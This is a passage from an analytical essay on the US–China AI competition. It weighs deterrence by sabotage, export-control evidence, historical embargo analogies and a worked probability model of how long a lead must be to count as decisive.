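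Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that a state that believes a rival is about to dominate it will consider sabotage with or without a published doctrine, and that agreed steps of escalation are better than improvised ones. They add that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a leader that refuses to stop, because protecting its projects would take money and time. But their first reply depends on states already seeing the danger. If China isn't yet racing, as Rendall and colleagues argue, then announcing that AI dominance justifies an attack could help create the fear that MAIM is supposed to manage.

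Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the dispute, with China as the state that feels threatened:

- a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless;
- if so, a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months;
- if so, a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that the whole dynamic slows AI by six months or more. But by Delaney's definitions, the first two steps are enough to produce that delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. The difference matters for a decisive lead because in the other 17% of cases, China has attacked and the United States keeps racing. A war is then possible, and the size of the final lead is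 very hard to predict.

The estimates are personal judgements, and the first depends on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, the threshold for military dominance is already very high, and sabotage raises it only a little.

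### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, rather than in the sudden leap that MAIM describes, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, to watch each other closely, to stay near the frontier, and to make their societies and data centres harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to prepare to withstand AI-enabled aggression, without trying to win the race or slow it.

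Resilience can lengthen or shorten the lead needed to dominate a rival, depending on who has it. The leader needs a longer lead if the follower has protected its armed forces, power grids and computer networks. It needs a shorter one if it has protected its own data centres, because sabotage would then delay it less. MAIM's supporters therefore object to heavily protected AI projects, while Mazarr thinks the same protection would remove the temptation to strike. A government that wanted only to make a decisive lead less likely would protect its armed forces, grids and networks and leave its own frontier AI project exposed, but few governments would willingly leave their most valuable technology open to attack.

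## What evidence supports the size of an effect

Most estimates of these policies' effects, such as the value of a higher compute ratio or the odds that a threat of sabotage works, come from models or one person's judgement. There are also a few historical cases in which a country tried to protect a lead by denying a rival materials or machines. Economists have begun to measure how American controls affected Chinese companies, but their studies cover patents, sales and software activity, not the AI gap between the two countries.

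### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949, a little over four years. It tried to prolong this lead by buying up the raw material. According to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Forecasters at the time disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last:

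| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960–65, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
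| CIA | July 1948 | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

All of these dates were too late. Gordin finds that people with more secret information tended to predict later dates. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and thought little of Soviet engineers. But he seems to have ignored the Soviet spies in his own project, and didn't foresee how much of the civilian economy Stalin would sacrifice for a bomb.

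The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate as its analysts did more work. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) attributes this partly to their belief that the West was succeeding in denying the Soviets ore and equipment. In early 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys and concluded that the Soviets lacked the ore, when they were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. The July 1948 estimate put the bomb five years away, but the Soviets had one 14 months later.

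An estimate of a rival's progress is not evidence that a control works if the estimate assumes that it does. For example, someone who assumed that export controls had stopped smuggling, and so counted only China's legal chips, would conclude that the controls had been very effective, but smuggled chips may have been a third of the total.

Gordin judges that the shortage of ore slowed the Soviet programme significantly, but we can't tell by how many months without a comparable programme that had plenty of uranium. Other countries' programmes are a weak comparison. No other country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project's three and a half years, although all of them knew that it was possible. Non-proliferation measures might explain this, but so might smaller budgets and fewer scientists. A statistical study would have to adjust for budgets, the number of scientists, and the fact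 that governments tend to impose the toughest restrictions on the countries that are trying hardest.

The US nuclear monopoly also provides little evidence about how long a lead must be to become decisive, because the United States never tried to use it to dominate the world. The analogy with AI is also weak on this point, because a few bombs can deter a country that has many, while a developer that reaches last year's AI capabilities may still face a leader with far better systems.

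### The embargo on computers

From 1949, the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The computer industry barely existed when the embargo began, so there is no earlier Soviet-bloc lag in computing to compare with the later ones.

Estimates made during the period changed little. *Time* reported that Soviet computers were three to ten years behind and that the gap was not closing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the lag at three years for internal memory and more than ten for high-performance magnetic storage, and expected it to grow slightly. The agency compared the dates on which each country first delivered equivalent civilian products, much as analysts now compare the release dates of AI models. The CIA thought that counting quality and production volume would add several years to the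 lag.

A steady lag is consistent with an effective embargo, but also with a badly run Soviet computer industry. The CIA's list of reasons for the lag included central planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas and poor customer support, but not the embargo. However, the agency thought that complete factories or detailed know-how from abroad could narrow a specific gap, at least for a time.

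The Soviet Union did not always make good use of the foreign computing technology it obtained. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a factory in Yerevan that could make 120 million bits of computer memory a year. In its first 18 months the factory made fewer than eight million bits, under 5% of capacity, because the Soviet metals were of poor quality. Galeev and Sastry describe a similar waste of smuggled computers in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. A truck factory, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to get the same IBM machine, and they often bid against one another.

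Tighter export controls did not obviously change what the Soviets acquired in the West. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* cites Soviet records that imply about 70% of the items they acquired there were under export controls. The share was about the same in 1976–80, when controls were looser, as in 1981–85. But it covers only successful acquisitions, so it leaves out the items that the controls blocked.

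The direction of cause is unclear too. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) argues that Western controls in the 1960s responded to changing economic and political conditions, and that Soviet policy then changed in response to the controls. Whether the controls appear to have worked also depends on what is measured. In 1988, three years after the CIA's gloomy report on Soviet computers, a Pentagon study warned that the Soviets were using bought or stolen technology to rapidly close the gap in weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*.

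Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom broadly worked, despite constant leaks, but they expect less from controls on China. China can cut off rare earths, sells technology worldwide, and recruits foreign specialists in a way the Soviet Union never could. Copying is also much faster now. Soviet copies of American microprocessors usually appeared four to seven years after the originals, while researchers in Shanghai had distilled OpenAI's o1 within two months of its announcement.

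### What controls did to Chinese companies

Economists can get closer to a causal estimate when a rule affects some companies and spares similar ones. They compare how much each group changed:

effect = change in affected companies − change in spared companies

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. An event study compares the groups separately for each week or year, which shows whether they were already diverging before the rule took effect.

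The best natural experiment comes from 2007, when the United States restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The draft covered 77 types of product, but officials removed 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the 18 removed types. Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to their earlier level, and other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. But the affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to the restricted products more than quadrupled.

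These findings support Jensen Huang's argument that controls encourage Chinese substitutes. They do not show that the controls narrowed any technological gap, because a company may do a lot of research just to replace what it used to buy. The two groups compared may also have differed in other ways, since officials removed products from the controls partly because they mattered less to the military or were available elsewhere.

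Studies of the Entity List, the American government's list of restricted foreign organisations, find more damage. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared listed Chinese companies with unlisted ones with similar patent records. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or 14.0% when adjusted for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but did not significantly affect solvency.

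These results may differ because losing goods pushes companies to invent substitutes, while losing contact with foreign experts makes invention harder. If so, chip controls may stimulate Chinese research more than limits on the spread of methods do. The evidence is too mixed to support a confident conclusion, though, since Albertson and colleagues also cite several studies in which listed companies patented more.

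All these studies compare Chinese companies with other Chinese companies, so their estimates can misstate the effect on the national lead. If a listed company's domestic competitors take over all its lost sales, the study records a large effect even though China as a whole loses no sales. If Beijing responds to the controls by subsidising the entire industry, both groups gain and the comparison doesn't capture that shared gain.

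### Why the AI gap is hard to use

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt at an event study in AI. It covers four American policy changes between August 2022 and December 2024 and counts forks on GitHub, which are copies of a software project that developers make to work on it. Around these dates, forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese series and 0.012 in the American one. The study also uses unrelated software projects as a second comparison.

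The result suggests that controls made open models more attractive to Chinese developers, but more forks don't necessarily mean better models. The researchers also inferred developers' nationality from the time of day, counting every hour as either Chinese or American, so developers in Europe and India ended up in one series or the other. One of the four policies, the CHIPS and Science Act, was a programme to strengthen the American industry, so the pooled figure doesn't measure the effect of restrictions alone.

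A similar study of the capability gap would have no unaffected country for comparison, and little useful data from before the first chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) fits a curve to the shrinking gap in Stanford's AI Index and uses it to project China's progress. The curve describes the trend under the controls and doesn't estimate what would have happened without them.

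A comparison of looser and tighter periods would need a lot of data. On Epoch's index, Chinese developers took between 3.8 and 9.4 months to match each of ten American records. That range implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, a study needs about this many records in each period:

16 × (standard deviation / size of the change)²

Strict chip controls add about one month in the rough model of compute and copying, and detecting a change of that size would take about 52 records in each period. American companies set about seven records a year, so researchers would have to wait more than seven years. The wait would be longer if one strong Chinese model matched several records at once, because those matches would not be independent.

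The usual measure of the gap can show an effect where there is none. Governments are likely to act soon after a strong Chinese release, when the gap is smallest. The gap then widens until the next strong release. Kimi K3 was about 4.4 months behind at its release on 16 July 2026. If no Chinese model had beaten it by 19 November, when the rule on remote access to chips took effect, the gap would have been about eight and a half months on the rule's first day. That is already close to the nine-month lag that Ahmed linked to chip controls and the crackdown on distillation.

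Timing also makes a rule's effect hard to measure. Companies can stockpile chips before the rule begins, which hides its impact until the stock becomes outdated. They can also start adapting before any rule applies to them. Allen reports in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the Chinese memory maker YMTC began replacing American technology in 2019, before it faced any significant American controls, and that more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full-time. Effects can also be delayed because it takes time to install chips in data centres and train models on them. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, relied on chips that Nvidia had designed for China after earlier restrictions.

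Other events in the same months can distort estimates of the effect of chip controls. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, find that American tariffs also reduced Chinese patent filings, so researchers could mistake damage from tariffs for damage from chip controls. A boom can also hide damage. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* finds that companies affected by the October 2022 controls increased research spending and patenting more than a comparison group, possibly because demand for AI chips was soaring.

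Policy can also affect the data used to measure its effects. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10–20% of China's computing performance, and it suggests that export controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive.

### Tracing one step at a time

Analysts can instead follow a policy through a single case and ask what would otherwise have happened. Allen cites a report that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, ordered one of the most advanced chipmaking machines in April 2018, before American pressure stopped the sale. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. This is good evidence that controls on machinery slowed Chinese chipmaking, because each step is specific and some are documented. The same article finds no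 serious slowdown in the quality of Chinese models, so there is stronger evidence that the controls affected chip production than that they affected models.

Such cases are easy to cherry-pick. Allen points out that China also advanced quickly in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States imposed no export controls. Anyone who credits controls with China's progress in chips has to explain why it did so well without them in those industries. He thinks a technology's complexity predicts China's progress better than the presence of controls does.

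### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Where data are scarce, researchers can ask experts. In March 2025 Allen wrote that a lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic "even with extremely aggressive export controls" (reported in Lim, 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S*). Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028 has a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is roughly the longest lead Allen considered realistic. Neither figure is an estimate of the effect of export controls, because that would also require a forecast of the lead under weaker controls.

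Forecasts also need to define exactly what they predict. In the 1940s many people expected a Soviet bomb in about five years, but some might have meant a working reactor, others a first test or a usable stockpile. Gordin warns that their agreement concealed different and sometimes contradictory reasoning, and agreement among AI experts in a survey could do the same. Similarly, the accuracy of the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast that China would stay three to six months behind depends on how the gap is measured. The average gap on Epoch's index was 6.5 months, slightly longer than forecast, but the gap for Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index was 1.5 months, shorter than forecast.

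A well-defined question could ask for the probability that the United States has a year-long lead at the end of 2028, first if it adopts strict controls and then if it doesn't. Subtracting one answer from the other still wouldn't give the effect of the controls. Suppose the government is more likely to adopt them when China is catching up:

| When the government decides, China is | Chance of this situation | Chance of strict controls | Year-long lead with strict controls | Year-long lead without them |
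|---|---|---|---|---|
| catching up | 50% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| falling behind | 50% | 20% | 50% | 40% |

In both situations, strict controls raise the chance of a year-long lead by ten percentage points. But a good forecaster who hears that the government has adopted them will infer that China is probably catching up:

P(lead | strict controls) = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%

P(lead | no strict controls) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%

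The difference between the conditional forecasts is minus eight points, which makes a helpful policy look harmful. Both forecasts are correct, but their difference reflects what the policy's adoption would reveal about the situation as well as what the policy would cause. Asking for separate forecasts at each possible size of the gap would remove this bias, but not biases from circumstances that nobody thought to include, such as a crisis over Taiwan that leads to both stricter controls and faster Chinese investment.

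### War games and scenarios

War games can reveal responses that a model leaves out, such as the mutual sabotage in MIRI's exercises. Writing a scenario such as *AI 2040* is useful in a similar way because it requires deciding who would do what and when, which lets critics dispute particular steps.

Neither method shows how often something would happen. The designers of a game choose the players' information and options, and the players don't bear the consequences of a war. Researchers could turn a game into an experiment by randomly assigning a policy to half the groups. But if a treaty reduced the share of games with a breakout from 50% to 30%, they would need about 93 games with the treaty and 93 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could run that many games with students or language models, but not with senior officials.

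### Which measurements would help most

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a better test than the national gap. The government filed it three days before it took effect, so developers had little time to stockpile. Some Chinese developers depended heavily on rented chips, while others had more of their own. Researchers could use private tests to compare how the two groups' models improve over the next 18 months.

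There are 20 ways to choose three of the six leading developers, so the three that relied most on rented chips would do worst by pure chance only one time in 20. Even this small sample could therefore give a useful result. The effect would have to be large to show up, but it may be, since Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double. Open releases could blur the difference, because the developers that kept their chips would help the ones that lost them.

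AI companies could measure the value of compute by giving randomly chosen research teams twice their usual allocation for a few months and recording how much faster they make progress. The square-root rule predicts a speed-up of about 40%. A much larger speed-up would strengthen the case that chip controls and mergers produce long leads. Companies could also tell a trusted auditor when they first discovered each important method, and the auditor could record when rivals began to use it. That would measure the rate of copying, to which the rough model is most sensitive.

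| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls lengthen the lead | Developers that lose rented chips fall behind other Chinese developers | They keep up despite having much less compute |
| Copying keeps the lead short | Chinese progress slows when distillers get less data, with compute unchanged | Progress continues at the same pace |
| Slowing down at home forfeits the lead | During a long American pause, Chinese developers advance almost as fast as before | They slow to half the earlier American pace or less, as they run out of new work to copy |
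| A treaty mainly helps cheats | In trials, inspectors miss most of the computer clusters that a cooperating government hides | They find most of them within months |
| Merging companies lengthens the lead | Research teams speed up greatly when their compute triples | They hardly speed up |
| Threats of sabotage restrain the leader | In randomised games, leaders hold back more often when rivals can make the threat | Both sides attack and keep racing |
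| A lead in AI feeds itself | Companies with larger private leads pull away faster | Rivals speed up just as much, and the gaps stop growing |

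## A worked calculation of the odds

The simple model of mean, spread and threshold can turn these arguments into probabilities. The numbers below are invented but plausible, and the results are an illustration, not a forecast. In this example, the United States leads China. A lead is decisive for either country if it exceeds 12 months when AI research becomes largely automated. The expected American lead at that time is 6 months, with a standard deviation of 4 months.

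Published estimates directly support only the six-month lead; the spread and the threshold are guesses. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months, and Epoch AI finds an average of seven months since 2023.

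### The baseline and three policies

To find the leader's odds, subtract the threshold from the mean and divide by the standard deviation:

(6 − 12) / 4 = −1.5

A table of the normal distribution, or the spreadsheet formula =NORM.S.DIST(-1.5,TRUE), converts that number into a probability of 6.7%. For China, the calculation is (−12 − 6) / 4 = −4.5, which gives about three chances in a million.

Suppose tighter chip controls raise the expected lead to 9 months. The leader's number becomes (9 − 12) / 4 = −0.75, and its odds rise to 22.7%. A 50% longer expected lead more than triples the odds because much more of the bell curve now lies beyond the threshold.

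If the United States instead slows down alone and its expected lead falls to 2 months, its odds of a decisive lead fall to 0.6% and China's rise to 0.02%. China's odds are still close to zero because it would have to go from 2 months behind to more than 12 months ahead.

A leader could lose those four months without halting for very long. Gan gives an equation for how a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped. If a six-month lead would take a year to disappear, the equation implies that four months of it would be gone after the first 5.7 months.

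The third policy is an agreement that freezes both countries' progress. The expected lead stays at 6 months, but the standard deviation falls to 2 months because neither side can surprise the other. While the agreement holds, the leader's odds are Φ(−3), or about 0.1%.

### When the agreement can collapse

Now suppose the agreement has a 15% chance of collapsing, and that the standard deviation after a collapse is 8, because compute has accumulated during the pause and a small difference in restart dates therefore matters a lot. A project that restarts 2.4 months early after a two-year pause makes as much progress in that time as it would have made in eight months before the pause, according to another of Gan's equations.

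After a collapse, the odds for the two countries are:

Φ((6 − 12) / 8) + Φ((−12 − 6) / 8) = 22.7% + 1.2% = 23.9%

Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

0.85 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 23.9% ≈ 3.7%

| Case | Mean lead | Standard deviation | American odds | Chinese odds | Change in total, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 4 | 6.7% | near 0 | |
| Tighter chip controls | 9 | 4 | 22.7% | near 0 | +16.0 |
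| The United States slows down alone | 2 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.02% | −6.0 |
| Agreement that always holds | 6 | 2 | 0.1% | near 0 | −6.5 |
| Agreement with a 15% chance of collapse | 6 | 2, or 8 after collapse | 3.5% | 0.2% | −3.0 |

Almost all of the 3.7% comes from the cases in which the agreement fails. If c is the chance of collapse, the agreement leaves the total odds where they started when:

(1 − c) × 0.1% + c × 23.9% = 6.7%

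If the probability that the agreement collapses is above about 28%, the agreement makes a decisive lead more likely than it would be with no policy. No published source gives a probability of collapse, but the 28% threshold is easier to judge as a yearly rate. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its total chance of collapse reaches 28% after a little over six years. At 10% a year, that takes about three years.

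China's odds start near zero, so any chance of collapse raises them. A common cap on capability that let China catch up would raise them further. With a mean lead of zero and the same 15% chance of collapse, the total chance of a decisive lead falls to 2.0%, or 1.0% for each country.

### Putting in better estimates

The leader's baseline odds vary widely across the AI Futures Project's range for the current lead, from 2.3% with a mean of 4 months to 15.9% with a mean of 8 months. Epoch's average of 7 months gives 10.6%.

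The table probably overstates the effect of chip controls by assuming they add three months to the lead. In the rough model of compute and copying, strict controls added about one month, which would raise the odds to 10.6% instead of 22.7%. Gan simulates chip restrictions in two ways. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the time it needs to catch a halted leader by 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it by 1.3 months. A longer catch-up time isn't the same as a longer lead, but these results also suggest a modest effect.

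Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months, for chip controls combined with action against distillation, implies a much larger effect. A mean of 12 months would put the odds at 50%, and a mean of 24 months at 99.9%. With the same threshold and spread, the odds therefore range from about one in ten to near certainty, depending on which estimate of the policies' effect is used.

The past record would support a standard deviation much smaller than 4 months. The times Chinese developers took to match American records on Epoch's index had a standard deviation of about 1.8 months, and using that figure would reduce the baseline odds to 0.04%. But the 1.8 months describes public models in a fairly stable period. A forecast also has to allow for private models, errors in measuring the lead, and the possibility that automated research breaks the old pattern. A standard deviation of 4 months is a rough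 allowance for all of this, and nobody has measured the correct value.

### The threshold matters most

The threshold has the weakest evidence of the three inputs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who finds it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an opposing view, in which military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones. If so, even a long lead in AI might not be enough.

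Past leads can't settle the question, because the threshold for a decisive lead depends on what AI can do at the time. By Epoch AI's measure, the American lead reached 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. This exceeded the 12-month threshold used here, but it didn't give the United States the power to dominate China, because AI could then do little AI research.

The next table changes the threshold for both countries and nothing else. Each percentage is the total for the two countries. The agreement raises the odds if the chance of collapse is above the figure in the last column.

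| Threshold | Baseline | Chip controls | Slowing down alone | Agreement, 15% chance of collapse | Break-even chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 77% | 18% | 51% | 2% |
| 9 months | 23% | 50% | 4.3% | 11% | 50% |
| 12 months | 6.7% | 23% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 28% |
| 15 months | 1.2% | 6.7% | 0.06% | 2.0% | 9% |
| 18 months | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.003% | 1.0% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold for a decisive lead from 12 months to 6 adds 43 percentage points to the baseline probability. The largest policy effect at the 12-month threshold is 16 points. In this example, uncertainty about how long a lead has to be to count as decisive can therefore matter more than any policy.

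The threshold can also determine whether an intervention raises or lowers the odds of a decisive lead. The agreement lowers the odds at 9 and 12 months but raises them slightly at 6. The expected lead equals the 6-month threshold, so the United States has an even chance of reaching it however narrow the spread is, and a collapse of the agreement adds some chance for China. At 15 or 18 months, the baseline odds are so low that a 15% chance of collapse is the larger danger. Chip controls and a unilateral slowdown each change the total odds in the same direction at every threshold because they work by shifting the mean lead.

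The probabilities at the most distant thresholds also depend on the shape of the distribution. In Epoch's record, the longest gaps are further from the average than the shortest ones. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the baseline has a longer upper tail, and gives 7.4% at a threshold of 12. At 18 it gives 1.7%, about 13 times the normal distribution's figure. The 0.1% in the bottom row is therefore much less reliable than it looks.

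Instead of choosing one threshold, we can weight several. Forecasts of how fast AI will improve are one possible source of weights, since a short lead is more likely to be decisive if progress is very fast. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gives a 30% chance that AI will go from fully automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it will take under three. Suppose the threshold is 6 months in the first case, 12 months if the transition takes one to three years, and 18 months if it takes longer. The weights are then 30%, 30% and 40%:

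0.3 × 50.1% + 0.3 × 6.7% + 0.4 × 0.1% ≈ 17%

The resulting probability is two and a half times the original baseline, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the fast case. Chip controls raise it to 30% and slowing down alone cuts it to 6%, but the agreement hardly changes it. The break-even chance of collapse falls from 28% to 17%. Lifland's forecast supplies only the weights, and the threshold matched to each speed is another guess. Later forecasts still leave the speed uncertain. Gan cites forecasts from October 2026 for the shorter step from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

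### Deterrence and partial enforcement

In this calculation, a threat of sabotage increases how far ahead the leader must be. If a rival could set the American project back by three months, the United States would need a 15-month lead instead of a 12-month one, and its odds would fall from 6.7% to 1.2%. A six-month setback would reduce them to 0.1%.

Those results assume that the sabotage would certainly happen and succeed. Delaney's estimates, from the earlier discussion of deterrence, imply a 42% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. Using that figure gives:

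0.42 × 0.1% + 0.58 × 6.7% ≈ 3.9%

An unreliable threat therefore removes less than half of the baseline risk, while a reliable one would remove nearly all of it. This calculation leaves out any war that the attacks might start.

Partial enforcement works the same way. If chip controls have a 50% chance of working fully and otherwise do nothing, the leader's odds are the average of 22.7% and 6.7%, which is 14.7%. If the controls are certain to work at half strength, the mean lead is 7.5 months and the odds are 13.0%. The average lead is the same in both cases, but the odds are slightly higher in the first because increasing the mean lead from 7.5 to nine months raises the odds by more than reducing it to six months lowers them.

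### What the calculation leaves out

The policies can affect one another. An agreement that freezes a nine-month lead, with a standard deviation of two months, leaves the leader with a 6.7% chance of a decisive lead even if the agreement never collapses, the same as with no policy. A 15% chance of collapse raises the total to 11%.

Chip controls might also make that collapse more likely, because a follower that expects to do badly in a race has more to gain by cheating. In Gan's example, an agreement can last 18.9 months if the leader's expected share of control after a race is 50%, but only 10.8 months if it is 55%. If the controls doubled the chance of collapse to 30%, the total in the combined case would be 15%. The controls could instead make collapse less likely, since a longer lead can make the leader more willing to pause, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

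There are also more than two competitors. If the leader had two rivals, each expected to be 6 months behind with a standard deviation of 4, it would have to be more than 12 months ahead of both to have a decisive lead. If the two leads varied independently, the odds would be 6.7% × 6.7%, or 0.4%. If the rivals always advanced together, the odds would stay at 6.7%. Real rivals copy each other and use many of the same methods, so the odds should be between these two figures.

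Finally, the calculation measures the lead on a single date. It counts a 13-month lead as decisive even if copying would soon erase it, but not a five-month lead that is about to grow. It also covers only the gap between the best models, so it leaves out the decisive economic advantage that Sytsma thinks a country could gain through deployment and infrastructure alone.
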